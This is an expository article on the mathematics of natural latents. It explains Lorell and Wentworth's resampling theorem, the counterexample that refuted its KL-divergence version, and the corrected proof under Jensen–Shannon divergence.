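# The Resampling Theorem for Approximate Natural Latents (Lorell and Wentworth)

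## What a natural latent is and why one would resample it

David Lorell and his collaborator John Wentworth call a hidden variable a natural latent if it carries nearly all of the information that two observed quantities share and very little else. They study natural latents to find out when one mind can translate its concepts into another's. The resampling theorem is a result in information theory about these variables. If we discard a natural latent's value and draw a new one using only one of the two observed quantities, the new variable does the same job almost as well. Lorell (2025) proved in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that none of the new variable's errors exceeds five times the sum of the old variable's errors.

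### The three conditions

The observables are two random variables, X1 and X2, with a given joint distribution P[X1,X2]. They might be two batches of rolls of the same die, or the detailed states of two separated regions of a gas. A latent Λ is any additional variable defined by a conditional distribution P[Λ|X1,X2], which together with P[X1,X2] fixes the joint distribution of all three variables. For example, the unknown bias of a die is a latent over its rolls, and its conditional distribution is the posterior over the bias given the rolls.

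Most latents are useless as summaries. A constant is a latent, and so is a complete copy of both observables. A natural latent has to meet three conditions, which are easiest to state with conditional mutual information. Write H for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. Then I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. The conditions are:

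- Mediation: I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. For someone who knows Λ, the observables are independent, so learning X1 is no further help in guessing X2.
- Redundancy through X1: I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0. X1 alone gives as much information about Λ as X1 and X2 together.
- Redundancy through X2: I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0. The same holds for X2 alone.

Mediation requires Λ to hold all the information that the observables share. A constant therefore fails mediation whenever X1 and X2 are dependent, although it satisfies both redundancy conditions. The redundancy conditions exclude information that only one observable contains, so a copy of both observables generally fails them, even though it satisfies mediation. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature satisfies all three conditions to a very good approximation, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either region and the fine details of the two regions are otherwise unrelated.

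Real examples almost never meet the conditions exactly, so the theory needs a measure of how far a latent falls short. Wentworth and Lorell's usual choice has been the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions U and V over the same outcomes,

D_KL(U‖V) = Σ U ln(U/V),

which is the expected log-ratio of the two, averaged under U. One can read it as the extra cost of predicting or compressing data that really come from U while using V as the model. It is zero only when U and V agree. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if V gives probability zero to something that can happen under U. With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

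Each condition amounts to a claim that the joint distribution factors in a certain way, and its error is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the factored one. Wentworth and Lorell set the conditions out in this form in *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025):

- εmed = D_KL(P[X1,X2,Λ] ‖ P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ])
- ε1 = D_KL(P[X1,X2,Λ] ‖ P[X1,X2] P[Λ|X1])
- ε2 = D_KL(P[X1,X2,Λ] ‖ P[X1,X2] P[Λ|X2])

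These three numbers equal the conditional mutual informations above. In ε1, the factor P[X1,X2] cancels from the ratio, leaving the expected value of ln(P[Λ|X1,X2] / P[Λ|X1]). This is H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2), or I(Λ;X2|X1). The same cancellation shows that ε2 is I(Λ;X1|X2). For mediation, P[Λ] cancels, leaving the expected log ratio of P[X1,X2|Λ] to P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ], which is the standard definition of I(X1;X2|Λ).

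A small example shows the size of these quantities. Let Λ be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and let X1 and X2 each copy it with an independent 10% chance of error. Since the copying errors are independent given Λ, the mediation error is exactly 0. The redundancy error is not 0, because X2 adds information about Λ even after X1 is known. If X1 = 1, the probability that Λ = 1 is 90%. Seeing X2 as well raises that to 98.8% if X2 = 1 and lowers it to 50% if X2 = 0. The average uncertainty about Λ is 0.325 nats after seeing X1 and 0.179 nats after seeing both. The difference, 0.146 nats, is the redundancy error ε1. By symmetry, ε2 is the same.

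That is a poor natural latent, since a second look at the data changes the estimate considerably. Cutting the copying error to 1% reduces each redundancy error to 0.041 nats. Larger observables can also reduce the redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell point out in *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) that two single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because one flip is far too little data to estimate the bias well. With two batches of many flips, either batch gives nearly the same estimate, so the bias is a good natural latent.

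### Translating between models

Two agents can make identical predictions and still have quite different variables in their models, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her latent is a function of whatever latent the other agent, Bob, uses. They assume that Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of the observables and on how to divide them into X1 and X2, and that each agent's latent mediates between these two parts.

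Their central result is that any variable redundantly present in both observables must be recoverable from any variable that mediates between them. Redundancy here has a stronger meaning than in the conditions above: each observable on its own must determine the variable, so that H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2) are zero or small. The exact case takes only a few lines. Suppose Λ′ is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, and suppose Λ mediates. Given Λ, the observables are independent, so the value of Λ′ computed from X1 is independent of the value computed from X2. But these are the same value. A quantity that is independent of itself has to be constant, so once Λ is given there is nothing left to learn about Λ′. In the approximate case the errors add up:

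H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, meaning the side that came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch determines her median exactly. The second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins very close to fair. Since the bias mediates between the batches, it must determine her median to within 0.058 bits. The paper's general bound includes the larger redundancy error twice, which gives 0.12 bits.

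The guarantee holds only for natural latents. Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, and he can also use X2. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whatever latent he picks, it must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This is relevant to AI safety if Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system. If a human concept is a natural latent over some part of the world, and the AI system predicts that part equally well with internal variables that account for its correlations, then the concept is a function of those variables. Someone trying to read the system's internals, or to specify a goal for it in human terms, would at least be looking for something that exists. Finding it is still hard, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, and the assumptions are demanding. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The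 Math* on LessWrong, the web forum where the two publish much of their work, noted that both learners need nearly the same low-level observations and the same beliefs about them, and that useful applications had so far been difficult to build.

How often this applies depends on how many natural latents the world contains. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that they are common. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed that the information about a system that matters far away from it fits into a fairly small summary, that such summaries are the objects and categories people ordinarily think with, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. *Natural Abstractions*, an outside review of the research, separates this hypothesis from the further claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of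 such concepts. A theorem about natural latents is relevant to that further claim, but leaves open whether minds converge on the same concepts.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The translation result needs a variable that each observable determines, but the three conditions in their mutual-information form do not require this. For example, attaching the outcome of an unrelated die roll to any natural latent gives a larger variable that satisfies all three conditions exactly as well as the original, because the roll has nothing to do with X1 or X2. Yet nobody could work out the roll from the observables or from another agent's latent.

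In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, a stochastic natural latent is a variable that satisfies mediation and the two redundancy conditions, and it may include noise. A deterministic natural latent satisfies mediation and has small H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because I(Λ;X2|X1) is at most H(Λ|X1). The converse is false. In the noisy copies example, the redundancy error through X1 is 0.146 nats, while H(Λ|X1) is 0.325 nats. Attaching an independent fair coin flip to Λ leaves the redundancy error unchanged but raises H(Λ|X1) to 1.018 nats, and attaching more coin flips would raise it without limit.

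Deterministic latents are easier to work with. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell show that any two of them over the same observables determine each other, up to the approximation error, so there is in effect only one. Two stochastic latents need only carry the same information about the observables, and may contain entirely different noise. But requiring determinism excludes some natural latents. When each observable consists of 500 rolls of the same die, for example, the die's bias is typically a good stochastic latent, but it isn't deterministic because the rolls leave its finer digits uncertain.

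If the conditions hold exactly, it is easy to show that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. The possible pairs of values fall into separate blocks, X1 and X2 are independent within each block, and either observable alone determines the block. The block label is a deterministic natural latent, and any exact stochastic latent amounts to that label plus noise. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove the same for the approximate case, and resampling was the first step of the proof they attempted in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025).

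### Redrawing the latent

Resampling a latent means discarding its value and drawing a new one from a conditional distribution. In the mildest version, which appears in *Natural Latents: The Math*, the new value is drawn from P[Λ|X1,X2]. This exactly preserves the latent's joint distribution with the observables and ensures that the latent depends on the rest of the world only through them.

In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (June 2024), Wentworth and Lorell resample the observables instead of the latent. They redraw every observable at once, each conditional on all the others, and use the redrawn set as the latent. The method is meant to find a natural latent when no candidate is known, and to rule out much better ones when the result is poor. They tested it on 24 normally distributed variables, each a noisy measurement of one hidden quantity. The constructed latent had a mediation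 error of 0.001 bits and a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, compared with 0 and 2.139 bits for the hidden quantity. Their proof requires at least three observables.

The resampling theorem keeps the observables as they are and redraws the latent from X1 alone. The new latent Γ has the joint distribution

P[X1,X2,Γ=γ] = P[X1,X2] P[Λ=γ|X1].

Γ is drawn using only X1, so redundancy through X1 now holds exactly. Γ also has the same relation to X1 as Λ did, so only its relation to X2 can change. That change should be small. The right-hand side of the formula is the factored distribution from the definition of ε1, so the KL divergence from the old joint distribution to the new one is ε1. If X1 already held nearly everything the observables reveal about Λ, resampling barely changes the distribution, and a latent that was nearly natural should remain so.

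In the noisy-copy example, Γ equals X1 with probability 0.9, so it differs from X2 with probability 0.244, whereas Λ differs from X2 with probability 0.1. The KL errors, in nats, are as follows.

| Error | Λ, 10% noise | Γ, 10% noise | Λ, 1% noise | Γ, 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy through X1 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Redundancy through X2 | 0.146 | 0.231 | 0.041 | 0.077 |
| Mediation | 0 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.035 |

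One error disappears and the other two grow, but neither grows more than the original errors would suggest. All the errors are smaller at the lower noise level, both before and after resampling. A theorem has to guarantee this limited growth for every joint distribution, including very lopsided ones. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) called even the part about redundancy "surprisingly tricky to prove". Their attempted proof used KL divergence, and the claim turned out to be false.

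## The first version, in KL divergence, and the counterexample that refuted it

Wentworth and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* on 21 August 2025. Suppose that Λ's two redundancy errors, measured in KL divergence, are both at most ε, and that every combination of values of X1, X2 and Λ has positive probability. Draw Γ from P[Λ|X1]. The theorem claimed that Γ's redundancy error is exactly 0 through X1 and at most 9ε through X2. (The post draws the new latent from X2, which is the same claim with the observables' labels exchanged.)

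Three distributions make the claim easier to handle:

- Q = P[X1,X2] P[Λ|X1], the joint distribution after resampling from X1
- S = P[X1,X2] P[Λ|X2], the joint distribution after resampling from X2 instead
- R = P[X1,X2] Σ P[x1|X2] P[Λ|x1], with the sum over the values x1 of X1

R is the distribution obtained by predicting Γ from X2 alone. This prediction averages P[Λ|X1] over the possible values of X1 given X2, which is the sum in R. The old errors are ε1 = D_KL(P‖Q) and ε2 = D_KL(P‖S), and Γ's redundancy error through X2 is D_KL(Q‖R). So the claim was that D_KL(Q‖R) is at most nine times the larger of D_KL(P‖Q) and D_KL(P‖S), whatever the distribution and however many values the variables can take.

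### The attempted proof

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so small divergences between Q and P, P and S, and S and R don't bound the divergence between Q and R. Wentworth and Lorell tried to avoid this problem by working only with tiny errors, where they expected KL divergence to behave like a squared distance.

Lorell and Wentworth first shrink the errors. They replace Λ with a diluted latent that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise a blank, a fixed symbol that Λ never takes. The blank appears independently of the observables, so both redundancy errors are multiplied by p. The resampled latent's errors are also multiplied by p, so dilution doesn't change the ratio of new error to old. If any distribution broke the bound, diluted versions of it would break the bound with arbitrarily small errors, so it would be enough to prove the theorem for errors that small.

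The second step replaces KL divergence with something geometric. For two distributions U and V that are close together,

D_KL(U‖V) ≈ 2 Σ (√U − √V)².

The sum is the squared Hellinger distance. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, and the Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between two such vectors, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Wentworth and Lorell derived the approximation by expanding the logarithm in powers of √U − √V and dropping the terms of third order and higher. They justified this by noting that KL divergence is at least as large as the squared Hellinger distance, so the distance between the two vectors goes to zero as the divergence does.

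The last step adds up the Hellinger distances from Q to P, P to S, and S to R. By the premises, P is within √(ε/2) of both Q and S. To bound the distance from S to R, hold X2 fixed and average over X1. This turns P[Λ|X1,X2] into the conditional distribution used in S, and P[Λ|X1] into the one used in R. Squared Hellinger distance is convex, so averaging both distributions in the same way cannot move them further apart, and S is within √(ε/2) of R. The distance from Q to R is therefore at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this bound and doubling the result gives 9ε.

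Wentworth and Lorell also used a computer to search for distributions that made the new error as large as possible relative to the sum of the two old errors. The worst ratio they found, read off a plot, was about 4. In these worst cases one old error was five to ten times the other, so they suspected that the true bound was about 4ε and that a direct bound on the distance from Q to S would prove it. When they added the mediation error to the sum, the worst ratio fell to roughly 1.

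### The flaw

Jeremy Gillen, another researcher on LessWrong, commented early on that he was suspicious of the shrinking step, which he said "feels like magic". In mid-October 2025, he and Alfred Harwood, who were working through the proof as part of a project with the research group Dovetail, reported a mistake in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The approximation in the second step holds only when V/U is close to 1 for the outcomes that matter, and dilution makes the errors small without bringing that ratio any closer to 1.

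Gillen and Harwood illustrated this with a variable that has two outcomes. Let U give the first outcome probability zp and let V give it zq, and let z shrink towards zero. The difference between √(zp) and √(zq) vanishes, as the proof requires, but the ratio of the probabilities is still q/p. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought the problem might not be fatal, because the expansion is multiplied by the probability of the outcome and so the neglected third-order term does go to zero. But the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, and the approximation never improves. For small z,

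D_KL(U‖V) ≈ z (p ln(p/q) − p + q), while 2 Σ (√U − √V)² ≈ 2z (√p − √q)².

The KL divergence and the Hellinger expression are both proportional to z, so shrinking z does not change their ratio. The KL divergence is 2.2 times the Hellinger expression if q is a hundredth of p, and 6.4 times if q is a millionth of p. The ratio grows without limit as q shrinks further.

The mistake affects only the end of the proof. KL divergence is at least the squared Hellinger distance, so small KL errors imply small Hellinger distances, and the triangle inequality still allows the distances for the three steps to be added. This correctly proves that the squared Hellinger distance between Q and R is at most 9ε. But it doesn't bound the KL divergence between them, because two distributions can have a small Hellinger distance and a very large KL divergence.

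Gillen and Harwood looked for the mistake in the proof because they had already found a counterexample. They had wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before trying to improve the proof, but their code returned a distribution for which the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the two old ones. They assumed this was a numerical error, and one of them spent a full day trying to trace it. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches, with almost all the probability on one outcome, and had dismissed them for the same reason. Rounding error was plausible because ordinary floating-point arithmetic is unreliable when a calculation combines probabilities of very different sizes. Gillen and Harwood therefore redid the calculation in sympy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and the distribution still violated the bound.

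The bound fails even when the mediation error is counted. In another of their examples, the new error was 9.77 times the largest of the three old errors and 3.39 times their sum, where the earlier search had suggested a factor of about 1. Wentworth and Lorell then extended the counterexample, using probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and found that they could make the ratio of the new error to the sum of the redundancy errors arbitrarily large. No constant can therefore replace the 9, which ruled out the looser bound that Gillen and Harwood had hoped to prove. The counterexample also invalidated the larger proof about deterministic latents that used the theorem, and Wentworth and Lorell said they were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

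### A counterexample that can be checked by hand

A much simpler distribution also refutes the theorem. Let X2 be a fair bit, and let Λ = X2. Let X1 be a question mark with probability e, independently of X2, and equal to X2 otherwise.

X2 determines Λ, so ε2 = 0. Λ also determines X2, so εmed = 0. X1 is erased with probability e. When this happens, X1 gives no information about Λ, which leaves one fair bit of uncertainty that X2 would resolve, so ε1 = e ln 2.

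Now draw Γ from P[Λ|X1]. If X1 is intact, Γ copies it and equals X2. If X1 is erased, Γ is a coin flip and is wrong half the time. Overall, then, Γ differs from X2 with probability e/2. Write h(q) = −q ln q − (1−q) ln(1−q) for the entropy of an event with probability q. The uncertainty about Γ is h(e/2) for someone who knows only X2 and e ln 2 for someone who also knows X1, so Γ's redundancy error through X2 is

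h(e/2) − e ln 2.

Its mediation error is the same, since Γ and X2 play symmetrical roles here.

| Erasure probability e | Old error ε1 (nats) | New error through X2 (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.129 | 1.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.0139 | 0.0421 | 3.0 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.39 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.03 × 10⁻⁸ | 14.7 |

For small e, the ratio is close to (ln(2/e) + 1)/(2 ln 2) − 1. It increases by about 5 each time e is divided by 1,000, so it has no upper limit. The conjectured factor of 4 fails when e is below about 0.005, and the claimed factor of 9 fails when e is below about 0.000005. Because ε2 and εmed are both zero, ε1 is also the sum of all three errors, so the factor of about 1 from the numerical search already fails at e = 0.1, where no outcome is especially rare.

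The theorem assumed that every combination of values has positive probability, but some combinations are impossible in the counterexample. The theorem still fails under that assumption, because mixing in a uniform distribution with a small enough weight makes every combination possible while changing the errors, and therefore their ratio, by as little as one likes.

Nearly all of the new error comes from the event that X1 is erased and Γ differs from X2, which has probability e/2 under the resampled distribution Q. The mismatch has probability 1/2 given X2 and the erased X1, but only e/2 given X2 alone. The logarithm of the ratio of these two conditional probabilities is ln(1/e), so the event contributes (e/2) ln(1/e) to the new error. As e shrinks, this contribution becomes arbitrarily large compared with e ln 2.

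Under the original distribution P, Λ always equals X2, so the same event never happens. KL divergence is an average under its first argument. The premise bounds D_KL(P‖Q), an average under P, so it puts no weight on mismatches between the latent and X2. The conclusion is about D_KL(Q‖R), an average under Q, where mismatches do occur and X2 alone predicts them badly. D_KL(Q‖R) can therefore exceed any fixed multiple of D_KL(P‖Q). Hellinger distance is symmetric and doesn't have this problem. In the erasure example, twice the squared Hellinger distance between Q and R stays near 2.17e, or about 3.1 times ε1, however small e becomes. Under JS divergence, which averages under both distributions, the new error also stays within a fixed multiple of the old ones.

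The example damages the theorem more than the intuition behind resampling. The new error in the second-to-last column still goes to zero as e does, but more slowly than ε1. The error goes to zero whenever Λ has a fixed, finite number of values, because resampling changes the joint distribution only slightly, and for such variables a slight change in the distribution changes the entropies only slightly. But the resulting bound depends on how many values Λ can take, and it isn't proportional to ε. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a constant that would hold for every latent.

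### What is still true in KL divergence

While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker inequality that they call chainability, crediting some back and forth with a language model. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* they posted it among their comments on the flaw:

D_KL(P‖R) ≤ D_KL(P‖Q) + D_KL(P‖S).

The right-hand side is ε1 + ε2. R is also the result of resampling twice, first drawing Γ from X1 and then redrawing it from X2. So after two rounds of resampling, the joint distribution's KL divergence from P is at most the sum of the two redundancy errors.

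The proof is short. Split the log-ratio into two parts:

ln(P/R) = ln(P/S) + ln(S/R).

The average of ln(P/S) under P is D_KL(P‖S). In ln(S/R) the factor P[X1,X2] cancels, so this part depends only on X2 and Λ. P and S give X2 and Λ the same joint distribution, so it makes no difference whether we average ln(S/R) under P or under S, and the result is D_KL(S‖R). Hence

D_KL(P‖R) = D_KL(P‖S) + D_KL(S‖R).

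The last step is to show that D_KL(S‖R) is at most D_KL(P‖Q), using the same averaging argument as in the attempted proof. For each value of X2, averaging P[Λ|X1,X2] over X1 gives S[Λ|X2], and averaging P[Λ|X1] with the same weights gives R[Λ|X2]. By the log-sum inequality, the KL divergence between these two averages is at most the average KL divergence between P[Λ|X1,X2] and P[Λ|X1], which completes the proof.

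The erasure example satisfies the inequality, since D_KL(P‖R) is about e/2 and the bound is 0.69e. But the resampling theorem requires a bound on D_KL(Q‖R), which grows out of proportion. Chainability does not bound it because D_KL(P‖R) is an average under P, not under Q.

Wentworth and Lorell hoped for similar inequalities with the mediation condition and with longer chains. Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples to the most general form, which covered arbitrary factorizations. They also conjectured a version for resampling from a single observable and then forcing the result to satisfy mediation, and a quick numerical test suggested a bound of ε1 + εmed. The same method proves this bound. Let M = P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ], and let M′ be the corresponding product for Q. Resampling from X1 preserves the joint distribution of X1 and Λ, so M and M′ differ only in the factor for X2 given Λ.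 The divergence from P to M′ is therefore εmed plus the divergence between the joint distributions of X2 and Λ under P and Q. Dropping X1 from P and Q cannot increase their divergence, so the second term is at most ε1.

The other option was to change the error measure. One early idea was to sum over the latent before taking the divergence, so that errors would concern only predictions about the observables. This fails for redundancy because summing P[X1,X2] P[Λ|X1] over Λ always gives P[X1,X2], so every latent would have zero redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell then listed two properties they wanted from a true distance. Forcing a distribution to satisfy one of the conditions should never push two distributions further apart, and the distance from P to its factored version should match the KL error. Euclidean distance between the probabilities seemed to meet the first requirement for the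 redundancy conditions, but they had trouble finding a distance that also met the second.

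## The proof in Jensen–Shannon divergence, step by step

In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell gave up on matching the KL errors and measured every error with Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. His theorem also covers the mediation condition, which the first version left out.

### JS divergence and JS distance

For two distributions U and V, let W = (U + V)/2 be their midpoint. Then

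JS(U,V) = ½ D_KL(U‖W) + ½ D_KL(V‖W).

JS divergence stays the same when U and V are swapped. W gives every outcome at least half the probability that U or V gives it, so neither log-ratio can exceed ln 2. JS divergence is therefore at most ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, and it reaches that value only when U and V have no possible outcome in common.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and draws a sample from U if it lands heads and from V if it lands tails. JS(U,V) is the mutual information between the sample and the coin, so it measures how much one sample reveals about which distribution it came from. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives the equivalent formula H(W) − ½(H(U) + H(V)), where W is the equal mixture of U and V. If U is a coin that always lands heads and V is a fair coin, then JS(U,V) is 0.562 − 0.347 = 0.216 nats.

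JS divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A fair coin is 0.216 nats from a coin that always lands heads and 0.216 nats from one that always lands tails, but the always-heads and always-tails coins are 0.693 nats apart, which is more than the sum. The square root of JS divergence, called the JS distance δ(U,V) = √JS(U,V), does satisfy the inequality, as Endres and Schindelin proved in 2003. In the example, the two shorter distances are 0.465 each, and the longest is 0.833, which is less than their sum.

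The proof also needs the data processing inequality. If we apply the same random operation to samples from U and from V, the JS divergence between the resulting distributions is at most the JS divergence between U and V. This is because the processed sample depends on the coin only through the original sample, so it can't contain more information about the coin than the original did.

### The theorem

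The proof uses the same distributions as before. P is the joint distribution of X1, X2 and Λ. Resampling P from X1 gives Q, resampling it from X2 gives S, and resampling it from X1 and then from X2 gives R. M and M′ are the mediated versions of P and Q.

The old errors are ε1 = JS(P,Q), ε2 = JS(P,S) and εmed = JS(P,M). The observables and the resampled latent Γ have joint distribution Q, with Γ in the place of Λ. Γ's errors therefore compare Q with its own factored versions. Resampling Q from X1 gives Q again, and resampling it from X2 gives R, so the new errors are

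ε1(Γ) = JS(Q,Q), ε2(Γ) = JS(Q,R), εmed(Γ) = JS(Q,M′).

Lorell's theorem gives these bounds:

- ε1(Γ) = 0
- ε2(Γ) ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε2)²
- εmed(Γ) ≤ (2√ε1 + √εmed)²

All three new errors are then at most 5(ε1 + ε2 + εmed). The theorem holds for every joint distribution, no matter how many values the variables take, even if some combinations of values are impossible. If the latent is drawn from P[Λ|X2] instead, ε1 and ε2 swap places.

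### The proof

The first bound is immediate, because the JS divergence of Q from itself is 0.

The second depends on the lemma JS(S,R) ≤ JS(P,Q) = ε1. To prove it, we can take a sample of X1, X2 and Λ, discard X1, and redraw it from P[X1|X2]. A sample from P then has the distribution P[X2] P[Λ|X2] P[X1|X2], which is S. A sample from Q then has the distribution P[X2] Q[Λ|X2] P[X1|X2], which is R. Applying the same random operation to two distributions cannot increase the JS divergence between them, so the lemma follows. Lorell proves it by averaging over X1 and using the convexity of JS divergence, which is an equivalent argument.

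The triangle inequality along the path from Q to P to S to R now gives

δ(Q,R) ≤ δ(Q,P) + δ(P,S) + δ(S,R) ≤ √ε1 + √ε2 + √ε1.

Squaring both sides proves the second bound.

The proof in Lorell's post is longer and contains a misprint. Its second lemma states that δ(Q,R) is at most √ε1 + √ε2, but the argument beneath it bounds δ(Q,S), which is what the proof needs. The printed statement is false, as the erasure example below shows. To bound δ(Q,S), Lorell applies the triangle inequality separately for each pair of values of the observables and combines the results with Minkowski's inequality. Applying the triangle inequality once to the joint distributions, with P as the intermediate distribution, gives the same bound.

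For mediation, the path runs from Q to P to M to M′. The first two steps have lengths √ε1 and √εmed, which leaves the step from M to M′. This time, forget X1 and redraw it from P[X1|Λ]. A sample from P then has the distribution P[X2,Λ] P[X1|Λ], which is M. A sample from Q has the distribution Q[X2,Λ] P[X1|Λ]. This is M′, because resampling from X1 leaves the joint distribution of X1 and the latent unchanged, so that Q[X1|Λ] = P[X1|Λ]. The last step is therefore also at most √ε1, and

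δ(Q,M′) ≤ √ε1 + √εmed + √ε1.

Squaring proves the third bound.

The argument for mediation requires that P and Q give X1 and Λ the same joint distribution. Forcing mediation on two arbitrary distributions would require redrawing X1 from a different conditional distribution for each, and the data processing inequality applies only when both distributions go through the same operation.

The factor of 5 comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives (2√a + √b)² ≤ (2² + 1²)(a + b). The two sides are equal when a is four times b. Since JS divergence can't exceed 0.693, the simple bound is informative only when the old errors sum to less than about 0.139.

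### Other measures that work

The proof uses only the triangle inequality and the fact that processing the data cannot increase the divergence, so any measure with both properties gives a resampling theorem. KL divergence has the second property but does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

*Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) lists squared Hellinger distance and total variation distance among the symmetric f-divergences. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the ratio of two distributions, and it cannot increase when both distributions are processed in the same way. Hellinger distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so its square satisfies the same three bounds as JS divergence.

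Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It obeys the triangle inequality without a square root, so the bounds become linear:

ε2(Γ) ≤ 2ε1 + ε2 and εmed(Γ) ≤ 2ε1 + εmed.

The erasure example shows that the factor of 2 here is the best possible. Its only old error in total variation is ε1 = e/2, where e is the erasure probability. The new redundancy error is e(1 − e) and the bound is e, so their ratio approaches 1 as e approaches 0.

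### The two examples again

In JS divergence, the noisy copies with 10% noise and the erasure example with small e have these errors, in nats:

| Example | Condition | Error of Λ | Error of Γ | Bound for Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies | Redundancy through X1 | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies | Redundancy through X2 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.317 |
| Noisy copies | Mediation | 0 | 0.021 | 0.141 |
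| Erasure | Redundancy through X1 | 0.216e | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure | Redundancy through X2 | 0 | 0.389e | 0.863e |
| Erasure | Mediation | 0 | 0.389e | 0.863e |

The erasure figures follow from the fact that P and Q differ only when X1 is erased. X2 then determines Λ under P, while Λ is a fair coin flip under Q. The JS divergence is therefore 0.216 in that case, and ε1 = 0.216e overall.

The new redundancy error compares Q with R, which predicts Γ from X2 alone, with an e/2 chance that Γ differs from X2. When X1 is erased, Γ is a fair coin flip under Q but nearly certain under R, which again contributes about 0.216e. When X1 is intact, Γ is certain under Q, and the e/2 chance of a mismatch under R contributes about (e/4) ln 2, or 0.173e. The total is 0.389e, more than the 0.216e that the misprinted lemma would allow.

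No log-ratio in the Jensen–Shannon divergence can exceed ln 2, so the ratio of the new error to the old error, ε1, stays bounded, unlike with KL divergence. The ratio is 1.40 at e = 0.1 and 1.69 at e = 0.02, and it levels off at 1.80 as e shrinks.

The erasure example reaches 45% of the bounds and the noisy copies example less than 20%, so the bounds may hold with smaller constants.

### Numerical tests

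The first version had failed, so readers had reason to check the second by computer. One LessWrong reader asked Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the test code, then posted the conversation under Lorell's post, warning that they had not read the code. The first program checked four distributions, and the theorem held for all of them. The second program used gradient descent to look for a distribution that broke the bounds. It crashed in all three attempts on the redundancy bound because its numbers became undefined within 200 steps. Claude then rewrote it to keep every probability above 10⁻¹⁰ and to start near the uniform distribution. The reader reported no counterexamples.

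As a control, the reader had Claude test the refuted KL theorem, once in the same conversation and once in a new one, in case the first conversation had biased it. Claude reported counterexamples both times. Lorell added his own tests to the post, using random sampling and a simple gradient search on three binary variables, and the bounds held in every case.

A search like this can only refute a theorem, and the reader's program was a weak search. It would have reported no counterexample even if its numbers had become undefined in every attempt. It also tried to maximise the new error minus the bound. When the theorem is true, this difference is never above zero, and a latent unrelated to the observables already reaches zero, so the search tends to move towards useless latents. Maximising the ratio of the new error to the bound would have been more informative.

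The program also ignored violations smaller than 10⁻⁶. In KL divergence, the erasure example violates the old bound of 9ε by at most about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, so a program with the same threshold would have missed that whole family of counterexamples to the KL theorem, which is known to be false. Wentworth and Lorell's own searches had also seemed to support the KL theorem. The case for the JS theorem therefore rests on its proof, which is short enough to check by hand, and the tests are mainly useful for catching algebra mistakes.

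### Is JS divergence the right measure?

JS divergence is at most about 0.35 times KL divergence. This follows from *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025), which gives the smallest KL divergence possible for any given JS divergence. So if all of a latent's KL errors are at most ε, the resampled latent's JS errors are at most about 3.1ε.

A small JS error does not imply a small KL error. Dorent and colleagues' analysis includes pairs of distributions with infinite KL divergence and finite JS divergence. Redundancy errors are less extreme, but they can still be very large in KL and tiny in JS. For instance, let X1 be a constant and X2 a string of a million random bits. Let Λ be a copy of X2 with probability 0.001 and a blank otherwise. X1 contains no information about the string, so the KL error of redundancy through X1 is 0.001 × 1,000,000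 × ln 2, or 693 nats. The JS error is at most 0.0007 nats, because P and Q differ only in the 0.1% of cases where Λ is not blank. JS divergence is sensitive to how often two distributions can be told apart, but it limits how much each such case contributes.

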